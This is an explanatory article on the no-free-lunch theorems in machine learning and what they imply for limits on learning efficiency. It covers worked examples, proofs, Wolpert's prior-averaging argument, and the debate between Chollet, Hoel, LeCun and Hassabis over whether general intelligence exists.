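# No-free-lunch theorems and limits on learning efficiency

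## What a ceiling on learning efficiency is

In machine learning, a program works out how to do something from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with fewer examples or less computation, which raises the question of whether there is a minimum that no method can go below, and whether it is the same for every task. Part of the answer comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results showing, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all conceivable tasks.

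Estimates of the trend are imprecise. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models (programs that learn to predict text) from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold saving each year, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They measured how much capability rises with extra computation among models that share a training recipe, and credited the rest of the rise to better software. Their central estimate is a sixfold saving a year, but the three model families with enough data gave anything from no saving to a factor of 50. *The least understood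 driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Anson Ho is the lead author of all three, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, though the essay also collects other people's estimates of several-fold a year.

None of this establishes the minimum resources needed for learning, because a steady rate of decline doesn't show where the decline will stop. Going further requires an account of what a learner does when it learns.

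### What a learner adds to the data

A learner is any procedure that takes training examples and returns predictions or behaviour for new cases. Suppose the examples are the numbers 2, 4, 8 and the task is to give the next one. Most people answer 16, because they see doubling. The numbers also fit the formula n² − n + 2, which gives the largest number of regions into which n circles can divide a plane. Under that rule the next number is 14. If the sequence simply repeats 2, 4, 8, the next number is 2. All three rules fit the data, and for any fourth number there is a rule that fits the data and gives that number next.

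So a learner that gives any answer is relying on something besides the data. Researchers call this inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one way of generalising over another that fits the same examples equally well. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, since a learner without it would have no basis for choosing one answer over another. In a neural network, the bias comes from the network's design and training procedure, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

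Whether a bias helps a learner depends on which problems the learner meets. Suppose every sequence in a puzzle book begins 2, 4, 8. A share p of the sequences keep doubling, and the rest follow the circle rule, which counts the regions formed by overlapping circles (2, 4, 8, 14). This is a simple task distribution, meaning a specification of which learning problems occur and how often. After three terms, learner D predicts 16 and switches to the circle rule if the fourth term is 14. Learner C predicts 14 and switches to doubling if the fourth term is 16. D needs no extra examples on a doubling sequence and one on a circle sequence, and the reverse is true for C. Averaged over the book, D needs 1 − p extra examples per sequence and C needs p.

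If nine sequences in ten are doublings, D averages 0.1 extra examples and C averages 0.9. If only one in ten is a doubling, the averages swap. At p = ½, both average 0.5. No learner can average fewer extra examples than the smaller of p and 1 − p, because it has to answer before it sees the fourth term, and the first three terms are the same in both kinds of sequence.

That smaller number is the least data (or computation) with which any learner could reach a stated performance. It sets a ceiling on learning efficiency because a learner is more efficient when it needs less data or computation to reach that performance.

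### Data and computation

Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and training-compute efficiency is how little computation, or "compute", it needs. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. People in AI usually mean compute efficiency when they say "efficiency". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute, either in training or in use. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests.

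Data and compute can partly replace each other. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a language model could do with a fixed 200 million tokens (fragments of words) of web text and no limit on computation. Under the usual settings, going over the same text more often or enlarging the model helps only until the model fits its training text too closely, and then its predictions on new text get worse. A much stronger penalty on large weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, prevented this. For the biggest models, the best penalty was about thirty times the usual one. The error on new text then fell steadily as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43. When the researchers trained several models separately and averaged their outputs, the error followed a curve that levels off at 3.34, or at 3.27 with settings chosen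 for averaging. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two methods combined, even with infinite compute.

A learner can therefore be close to the ceiling for one resource and far from the ceiling for the other. The experiment also shows how easy it is to mistake the limit of one method for a ceiling. The figure of 3.43 is the best that one recipe could ever do, extrapolating from four model sizes to infinity, and a fairly simple change to the recipe got below it. A ceiling has to hold for every possible learner, including ones nobody has thought of, and experiments on known recipes cannot establish that. The reduction in tokens also varied with the material. When Kim and colleagues continued training on mathematical text, averaged models did better with 4 billion tokens than the default procedure did with 73 billion. They put this reduction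 at 17.5-fold, though against a different baseline.

The definitions need a stated performance because one learner's advantage over another can change with the performance level. An experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor above 20,000, but that is five powers of ten beyond the largest run, too far to be reliable. If the pattern holds even roughly, no single number describes how much better the transformer learns, even on the one task of predicting text. Two changes whose advantage grows with compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model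 size and quantity of text, may account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023.

Estimates of yearly software progress mostly combine gains from better learning algorithms with gains from better training data. A ceiling on learning in the strict sense concerns only the algorithm, with the supply of examples held fixed. Epoch AI's essay argues that most of the gains may come from better data, and a smaller part from better algorithms. Choosing examples more carefully can improve results without changing the algorithm. So can distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

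### Three claims that get run together

A "universal ceiling" can mean at least three things. To distinguish them, let c(A, T) be the number of examples, or the amount of computation, that learner A needs to reach the stated performance on task T.

The puzzle book shows that no learner is best at everything, meaning that no A satisfies c(A, T) ≤ c(B, T) for every task T and every rival B. On doublings, c is 0 for D and 1 for C, and on circles these values are reversed. A learner that matched the better of the two on both tasks would have to answer both 16 and 14 at the same point. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result.

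If any learner can do a task, there is also a minimum number of examples and a minimum number of arithmetic steps needed to do it, because both are whole-number counts and any set of such counts has a smallest member. These minimums can be trivial. If the task is one particular puzzle with one particular answer, a program that prints the answer and ignores the examples succeeds with zero examples. For a minimum to measure anything about learning, the task has to leave open which of several answers is right, as the puzzle book does, and that makes it a task distribution.

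Finally, there is the claim that learning always requires the same minimum resources, whatever is being learned. A very short program can print a file of a million zeros, but for a file recording a million flips of a fair coin, there is almost certainly nothing much shorter than a program that contains the whole record. The two files differ in Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. A counting argument shows why the coin flips are hard to compress. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

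A learner biased towards constant sequences can predict the file of zeros correctly after a handful of examples. On the file of coin flips, no learner can expect to be right more than half the time, however much data or compute it has, so a stated performance of 90% accuracy is out of reach. The least data or compute needed therefore ranges from almost nothing to infinity, depending on the task. A single figure for all of learning must then be some kind of weighted average over tasks. If P(T) is the weight of task T, the figure is the minimum, over all learners A, of the sum of P(T) · c(A, T) over all tasks. For the puzzle book, it is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

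How many times more efficient a learner could be than today's methods also depends on the weights. In a book where nine in ten sequences are doublings, learner D is already at the ceiling. In a book where nine in ten are circle sequences, the same learner needs 0.9 extra examples on average, while the minimum is 0.1, so a ninefold improvement is possible.

Every task has a minimum amount of resources needed to learn it. This alone doesn't imply that learning in general has a minimum, and a general minimum wouldn't imply that one ideal learner attains it on every task. Both inferences might be repaired by a reason to prefer one weighting of tasks over the rest, or by some fact about real tasks that makes the choice of weighting unimportant. Most of the serious disagreement is over whether either is available.

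### Why forecasters care

People who forecast AI progress usually work with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with software ten times as efficient counts as 10²⁶. They count gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. The ceiling matters to them because of a possible feedback loop: if AI systems take over AI research, they could improve their own software without any new chips, and each improvement might speed up the next. In simple models of this loop, progress goes to infinity. Real progress would have to stop at the ceiling, if not sooner, so the distance to the ceiling limits how far software alone can carry AI. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts that distance at roughly 13 OOMs. The current trend, a tenfold gain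 a year, uses up one OOM annually, so a ceiling three OOMs away would end it in about three years. Sample efficiency also affects the forecasts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The author expects such shortages to slow the process without stopping it, and how much they slow it depends on how few examples a learner needs.

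Researchers hold four competing views on whether there is a universal ceiling to measure that distance to. Some think every learner is specialised, so "learning in general" is not an ability that could have a limit. Others reply that real-world tasks share a great deal of structure, so theorems about all conceivable tasks have little bearing on them. A third view, which grew out of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, is that an idealised universal learner that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs supplies one standard for every task a computer could generate. The fourth is that a ceiling exists, but only for a stated task distribution.

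## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The four views all accept the no-free-lunch theorems as mathematics but disagree about what follows from them, partly because the name covers several results that people often cite interchangeably. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner that beats chance in some situations must fall short of chance by an equal amount in others. David Wolpert had written up a version two years earlier, and he gave a fuller treatment in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) report in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist D. Haussler.

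### Averaging over every possible task

Suppose there are only four kinds of mushroom. The cap is red or brown, the stem is ringed or plain, and each kind is edible (E) or poisonous (P). A learner knows that the red ringed kind is poisonous and the brown ringed kind is edible, and must guess about the two plain-stemmed kinds. If it goes by cap colour, it will guess that the red one is poisonous and the brown one edible, which is labelled PE in the table below.

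The truth about the plain-stemmed kinds could be any of four things. The table gives the number of correct guesses in each case.

| Guess (red, brown) | Truth EE | Truth EP | Truth PE | Truth PP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| EP | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PE | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row contains one 2, two 1s and one 0, so every guess gets one of the two kinds right on average. Guessing by colour does no better than guessing the opposite.

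This calculation does not depend on the labels of the ringed kinds. There are sixteen ways to label all four kinds, and the labels of the ringed kinds divide them into four groups of four. Within a group the learner has the same data, so it makes the same guess, and the table applies. Averaged over all sixteen labellings, every learner gets half of the unseen kinds right.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose there are N possible cases and k possible labels, and the learner sees the correct labels of m cases, with m smaller than N. Group the kᴺ possible labellings by the labels they give to the m seen cases. Within a group, the learner always makes the same guess about any given unseen case, while each of the k labels is correct in an equal share of the group. The guess is therefore right for exactly 1/k of the group. This holds for every unseen case and every group, so every learner's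 error on unseen cases, averaged over all labellings, is (k − 1)/k, or 90% with ten labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the theorem in this form.

With two labels, all learners that don't use randomness have the same distribution of scores across the possible labellings of the unseen cases, not just the same average. For example, ten unseen cases can be labelled in 1,024 ways. Any set of guesses is entirely right for one of these labellings, entirely wrong for another, and exactly half right for 252.

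"Learner" here means any function from data to guesses, even an unreasonable one. Wolpert's example compares cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners, with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, the researcher hides some of the examples, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the candidate that predicts the hidden examples best. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the candidate that predicts them worst. Both procedures turn data into guesses, so both count as learners, and Wolpert showed that they have the same average.

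The same thing happens when the task is to continue a sequence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three days and predicts each morning whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one. A method that expects tomorrow to resemble today therefore does as well as one that expects the opposite, counted across all eight histories.

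*No Free Lunch Theorems*, a reference site on these results, lists the conditions in Wolpert's basic version: the labels contain no noise, the score is the share of wrong answers, and only cases outside the training set count. The result holds even when the labels are noisy. Suppose a mushroom makes some eaters ill and not others. For every situation in which a guess about it is wrong 30% of the time, there is a mirror situation in which the same guess is wrong 70% of the time, so weighting all such situations equally again gives an average error rate of one half. It also doesn't matter which cases the learner sees, as long as the selection ignores the labels.

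Under some scoring rules, one learner beats another even when every labelling counts equally. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is the squared distance between guess and truth. The average penalty is 2/3 for a guess of 1 and 5/3 for a guess of 0, so a learner that always answers 1 beats one that always answers 0. Wolpert's companion paper *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) discusses such exceptions.

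People often cite Wolpert's theorem for the claim that no single model can be best at everything. For error on unseen cases, the claim does follow from the theorem. If one learner did at least as well as another on every labelling and better on some, its average performance would be higher, which the theorem rules out. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects that the theorem is instead about the impossibility of learning from data without making assumptions. The objection is half right, because the popular claim is much weaker than the theorem, and the puzzle book established it with just two kinds of sequence.

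### Why only unseen cases count

Over all four kinds of mushroom, a learner that repeats the labels in its data gets three right on average (both ringed kinds and one of the plain ones), while a learner that reverses those labels gets one right. Their scores differ only because the first learner repeats labels it has already seen. Leaving out the seen cases isolates the part of the task that requires generalising.

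Wolpert considers this off-training-set error the more natural measure. Most of learning theory uses the error on a fresh draw, which may repeat a case from the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert's choice fits the noise-free setting better than the noisy one. If seven in ten people who eat a kind of mushroom get ill, a learner that has seen one person eat it and stay healthy still has more to learn about it.

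The choice of measure also explains why the theorem is compatible with the guarantees of learning theory. Learning theorists have proved, roughly, that if a learner can choose only from a limited set of rules and has a large sample, its error on fresh draws will probably be close to its error on the sample. They usually gauge how limited the set is by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Wolpert showed that a low error on the sample, a small dimension and a large sample do not together imply that the error on unseen cases is probably low.

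To see why both results hold, suppose there are a million kinds of mushroom, every labelling is equally likely, and a learner has only two rules, "all edible" and "all poisonous". A sample of 100 different kinds will nearly always be mixed. Both rules then do badly on the sample and about as badly on the rest, as the guarantee implies. About once in 10³⁰ samples, all 100 kinds are edible. The "all edible" rule then fits the sample perfectly but is still wrong about roughly half of the remaining kinds. The guarantee limits how often a sample misleads the learner, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem concerns the unseen cases once the sample is drawn, whatever it contains.

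### The worst case

The averaging theorem relies on counting every labelling equally. A theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) uses no weighting of tasks. It concerns problems with two labels and measures error on fresh draws, including draws that repeat a training example.

For any learner that sees m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible cases, there is a task on which some rule makes no errors but the learner, with probability at least 1/7, has an error of at least 1/8. A task here is a probability distribution over cases and their correct labels, and the probability of 1/7 is over the random draw of the learner's examples.

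Harvey's lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory* (2018) give a short proof in which cases are drawn uniformly from the domain and a fair coin toss sets the correct label for each case. The learner has seen at most half of the domain, so a newly drawn case is unseen with probability at least ½. The label of an unseen case is independent of everything the learner has seen, so the learner guesses it wrong with probability ½. The learner's expected error is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

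That figure is an average over all labellings, so at least one labelling must give an expected error of ¼ or more. For that labelling, let q be the probability that the learner's sample gives an error of at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so ¼ ≤ q + (1 − q)/8, which gives q ≥ 1/7.

The choice of 1/8 and 1/7 is arbitrary. If the learner sees at most a tenth of the domain, the same argument gives an expected error of at least 45%, and a probability of at least 37% that the error reaches 1/8. Domains are usually so large that any real sample covers a tiny fraction of them. Thirty yes-or-no features define about 1.07 billion possible cases, so the theorem still applies to a learner that has seen 500 million examples.

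In the theorem, the learner and the number of examples m are fixed before the bad task is chosen, so the bad task can be different for every learner and every m. The theorem doesn't imply that there is a single task on which every learner fails, or one on which a given learner fails however many examples it sees. On a finite domain, a learner that memorizes its examples will eventually master any noise-free task, provided every case that matters keeps turning up.

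In the theorem, the learner that succeeds where another fails can be one that outputs the correct rule whatever data it gets, like a program that prints the answer to a single puzzle. Its success shows only that the task has a correct rule and that some learner happens to favour it, not that a better method of learning exists.

Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, checked the textbook's proof by computer using Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The 2026 text of Hirata's proof covers infinite domains as well as finite ones, because the argument needs only 2m cases to build the bad task. In the central step, for any case v that the learner hasn't seen, Hirata pairs each labelling with the one that differs from it only at v. The learner gets the same data under both labellings, so it makes the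 same guess at v, and that guess is right for exactly one of them.

The worst-case theorem allows some learners to be better than others. It applies to both the learner that remembers its examples and the one that reverses them, even though the first can beat the second on every noise-free task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the defensible general lesson is the weaker claim that every learner that works from data alone fails in some situation where another such learner does well. They point out that this claim follows from the averaging theorem without its uniform weighting, and that Belot (2021) proved counterparts for infinite sequences.

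### Searching instead of predicting

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, where the aim is to find a good option by trying options one at a time. For example, an engineer tuning a machine may have many possible settings and can learn each one's score only by trying it. Averaged over all possible assignments of scores to settings, hill climbing, which moves from each setting to its best neighbour, finds high scores just as fast as hill descending, which moves to the worst.

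Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. A strategy opens each box once and may use what it has found so far to choose the next box. The results in order, such as "empty, prize, empty", form a record. Anyone who knows the strategy can work out from the record which box each entry refers to, and so reconstruct the arrangement. Two different arrangements therefore can't produce the same record. Since there are eight arrangements and eight possible records, each record comes from exactly one arrangement, whatever the strategy.

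It follows that any score that depends only on the record has the same average for every strategy. Each strategy finds its first prize in the first box it opens for four of the eight arrangements, in the second box for two, and in the third for one. The remaining arrangement has no prizes. Wolpert and Macready prove the general case by induction on the number of trials and extend it to strategies that use randomness. They also prove a version for problems that change during the search.

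Unlike the averaging theorem for prediction, this result still holds when many arrangements are excluded. If exactly one of the three boxes contains a prize and the three positions are equally likely, every strategy that never reopens a box needs one, two or three openings, for an average of two. But if the prize is never in the third box and is equally likely to be in either of the others, opening the first box and then the second takes 1.5 openings on average, while starting with the third takes 2.5.

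The difference lies in a property called closure under permutation. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the options always gives a function in the set. The set with a prize in any one of the three boxes has this property, but the set that excludes the third box does not. Wolpert and Macready had already noticed that their result still holds if one averages only over the reshufflings of a fixed list of scores. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) proved that when every function in a set has equal weight, all search strategies perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

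Igel and Toussaint then showed how rare such sets are. Functions that share the same list of values, in any order, form a block, and a closed set contains either all of a block or none of it. With three boxes and two possible contents, there are four blocks, one for each possible number of prizes, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. With eight boxes, there are nine blocks, so 511 of about 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets are closed.

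The rarity of closed sets is weaker evidence against the theorem's relevance than it looks. The count treats every set of functions as equally worth considering, and critics object to the same kind of equal weighting in the theorem itself. A set can also narrowly miss being closed. For example, removing one function from the full collection for eight boxes breaks the condition but changes any strategy's average by a negligible amount. A better reason to doubt that real search problems are closed is that options usually have neighbours. If nearby settings of a machine tend to give similar scores, shuffling the scores at random will usually destroy that similarity.

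Closure under permutation is the right condition for a no-free-lunch theorem about search, but not for one about prediction. If exactly one of three boxes holds a prize, a learner that predicts "empty" for each unopened box will, on average, beat one that predicts "prize". Knowing the number of prizes helps with prediction but not with choosing which box to open next.

In prediction, too, average performance can be equal without a uniform weighting. Suppose that an even number of the four kinds of mushroom are poisonous, and that all eight such labellings are equally likely. After the learner sees the two ringed kinds, two possibilities remain for the plain ones, and every guess gets one right on average. For example, if one ringed kind is poisonous and the other is edible, the plain kinds must be EP or PE. A guess of EE gets one right either way, and a guess of EP gets two or none. But if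 the learner sees a third kind, it can work out the fourth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues found a class of weightings that keep average performance equal, all of which preserve a certain symmetry.

The theorems above assume a finite number of options. Toussaint's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024) consider a continuum of options, such as every possible temperature. He uses a simple sufficient condition for the theorem, that the value at one point carries no information about the value at any other. Auger and Teytaud (2008), whom he cites, argue that no distribution over functions of the usual mathematical kind meets this condition on a continuum, so "continuous lunches are free". Toussaint leaves the technical point to mathematicians but thinks the practical lesson survives in a modified form. If the value at one point gives no information about values at points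 that are not close to it, no search strategy can do anything clever. He calls the theorem almost trivial and says the hard part is interpreting it.

### Averaging over priors

An obvious objection to the averaging theorem is that it assumes its conclusion. If every labelling is equally likely, the examples a learner has seen carry no information about the ones it hasn't, so no learner can use them to predict the rest. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept that Schaffer's law is true but argue that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Lattimore and Hutter make the same point by noting that, under a uniform weighting, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky rather than a green one tomorrow.

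Wolpert replies by considering all possible priors, meaning all weightings of the possible tasks, instead of assuming the uniform prior. He then asks how often one learner beats another across these priors.

In the mushroom example, let w(PE) be the weight a prior gives to the possibility that the red plain kind is poisonous and the brown plain kind edible, and define w(EP) likewise. According to the table, the learner that goes by colour and guesses PE expects to get 2w(PE) + w(EE) + w(PP) right, while the learner that goes against colour and guesses EP expects 2w(EP) + w(EE) + w(PP). The difference is 2[w(PE) − w(EP)]. Swapping the two weights gives another valid prior, under which the second learner leads by the same margin. Every prior that favours one learner is therefore matched by one that favours the other equally, so the two learners do equally well when averaged over all priors.

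Similarly, learner D, which expects doublings, beats learner C in any puzzle book where more than half the sequences are doublings. But if p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both learners average half an extra example.

Wolpert concludes that the uniform prior is typical rather than a pathological exception. Pointing out that the real world isn't uniform is therefore not enough to justify preferring one learner, because the departure from uniformity might favour the other. Wolpert and Macready make the same argument for search: the existence of some structure gives no reason to prefer an algorithm unless one knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. Wolpert still says that some learners do better than others in practice, because the real world's distribution is non-uniform.

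Sterkenburg and Grünwald are unconvinced, because counting every prior equally needs a justification just as the original assumption did. Wolpert replies that moving up another level gives the same result, but that only repeats the assumption of equal weights. By symmetry, an even mixture of all priors is the uniform prior, under which a thousand years of blue skies would not make a blue sky tomorrow any more likely.

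They also question what the probability of a learning problem could mean. If it is a degree of belief, there is no special reason to start with a uniform distribution, and statisticians and philosophers have largely given up the idea that ignorance requires one. Wolpert seems to have in mind a physical chance that a sufficiently powerful calculation could derive from the laws of nature. He doesn't show that such chances exist or explain why they would be uniform.

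Wolpert's argument still shows that "my learner is a good one" does not follow from "the world has structure", since the twin prior has just as much structure. It does not refute the inference from "red mushrooms have usually been poisonous" to "go by colour", unless one has already agreed to ignore experience. The remaining conclusion is close to his 1992 position that pure reasoning cannot exclude a universe in which no learner is better than any other. That limits what anyone can prove without premises about the world, but it gives no estimate of how likely such a universe is.

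### What the theorems leave open

The theorems have no bearing on which learner is best for a given task distribution. In the mushroom table, each guess has a row of scores that adds up to four. A distribution gives each column a weight, and the best learner is the one with the highest weighted total. Wolpert and Macready describe this geometrically, with each algorithm and each distribution as an arrow in a space that has one dimension per possible problem. Performance depends on how closely the two arrows align.

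Learners with equal averages can also differ in risk. A learner that tosses a coin for each plain-stemmed mushroom expects one correct answer whatever the truth is, while a learner that always says "edible" gets two, one or none right, depending on the truth. Wolpert and Macready construct two search algorithms for a problem with three options and three possible values. The first beats the second by two points on one function, but the second never beats the first by that much. The second makes up the difference by winning by smaller margins on other functions. They add that nobody knew how common such asymmetries were.

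The no-free-lunch theorems do not account for computation. Wolpert and Macready measure a search by the number of distinct options it tries and exclude running time. The theorems for prediction treat a learner as a function from data to guesses, so two programs that always make the same guesses count as the same learner, even if one needs a thousand times as much arithmetic. The theorems therefore allow one program to use less computation than another on every task, and they imply little about training-compute efficiency.

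The theorems imply a minimum amount of training data in one case, where all labellings with two labels are equally likely and test cases are drawn uniformly from the whole domain. A learner that has seen a share s of the cases can get those right and, on average, half of the rest, so its expected accuracy is at most s + (1 − s)/2. To reach 90%, it must see 80% of the domain. Any learner that remembers its examples reaches this bound. This limit on sample efficiency holds only when memorising is the only way to learn. When the tasks have patterns, the minimum depends on the task distribution.

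## The view that every learner is specialised

Some AI researchers hold that general intelligence, the ability to learn anything, doesn't exist in people or machines. This is a stronger claim than saying that the ceiling on learning efficiency depends on the task distribution. In their view, every learner is a specialist, and the human mind looks general only because people seldom meet the tasks it would fail at.

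In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued that every learner is specialised. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

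Chollet argues that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out general intelligence, because no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He also cites as evidence the AI programs of 2017, which each did one job, such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories. He writes that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's "in the problem of being human".

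Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubts that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A baby's brain comes with expectations about its body, such as hands that can grab and eyes that sit on a moving head, and Chollet thinks the baby needs them to take control of that body. This inductive bias lets the baby learn from far fewer examples in one kind of body but would be a serious handicap in another. Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows whether the bias is fixed or is a starting point that experience could overturn. Chollet's own summary of the essay, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, adds that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

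The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reached a similar conclusion in the same year by thinking about evolution. In an essay now in The Intrinsic Perspective, he avoids relying on the theorem because it counts every possible problem equally. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that whatever adapts an organism or a neural network to one job makes it worse at another. An organism fitter than every living species in that species' own habitat would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, divide faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says anyone can define such an organism but nothing could produce one. He thinks the same of a mind that plays perfect Go, factors huge numbers, bluffs at poker and tells funny stories.

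A reader commented below the essay that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so getting better at some problems need not mean getting worse at others. A learner faces trade-offs only when it is already at the limit of what is possible. In the puzzle book, a learner that expects 2, 4, 8 to repeat needs one extra example on every sequence, while learner D needs one only on circle sequences. Switching from repetition to doubling therefore helps on some sequences without hurting on any, because it would hurt only on sequences that repeat, and the book has none. In a later note, Hoel concedes that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks. He expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

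Blake Richards, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, gave a more careful version in a 2022 interview. He says the theorem proves that nothing can be good at every possible task, but he grants that these include bizarre tasks nobody cares about, so the theorem can't settle whether one system could do everything people want. For that question he relies on experience with training neural networks. Large language models carry over well to other language tasks, but in his reading of DeepMind's results for Gato, a single network trained on many kinds of task, training within a domain still helped more than training across all of them. He therefore expects separate systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation. Unlike the mathematical claim about all possible tasks, this is an engineering forecast that a good enough generalist would refute.

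### How few of all possible problems people can handle

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use these ideas to take a position on where the whole field should go. One of the four co-authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. They say people think of humans as general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and abstract thinking, and humanity as a whole seems able to train someone for any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do and then uses humans as the model of it.

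Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. He is as well adapted to chess as any human has been, yet a program that is not particularly hard to write plays much better. They argue that Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by human standards. LeCun makes the same point in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he mentions a $30 gadget that can beat its owner at chess.

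Goldfeder and colleagues also write that humans, with finite memory, time and attention, handle "only a tiny sliver" of all possible problems. For a learner with limited memory, counting gives an upper limit on this fraction. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ kinds of mushroom, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways to label them as edible or poisonous. Fifty features give about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ kinds. A learner with 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, has 2 to the power 10¹⁵ possible memory states, so it can represent at most that many labellings. That is less than one in 2 to the power 10¹⁴ of all the labellings.

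The claim is true, but it is equally true of every finite system. A thousand times as much memory only raises the limit from fifty features to sixty. The count can't distinguish a human from an octopus, or either of them from the best learner that physics allows. It also doesn't show that the missing labellings are a loss. Nearly all of them are as patternless as a record of coin flips, and anyone setting one as a task would have to supply the whole table of answers. LeCun himself says in *Learning Abstractions* that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random except the tiny number of things the measure counts as simple.

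Tasks that have a short description but are hard for people are better evidence that humans are specialised. Chess is one, and Hoel gives the example of finding the two pixels on a television screen that have the same colour, which takes a few lines of code. These problems do have a pattern, so people's difficulty with them suggests that evolution shaped human abilities for survival, as LeCun says, rather than simply for whatever is easy to describe.

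### General or universal intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public dispute over this argument in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

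Universal intelligence, a term from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could generate. Hassabis seems to mean something weaker by general intelligence, the ability to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution of tasks it learns, but his claim is about what the design could do with enough time and memory. He says that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

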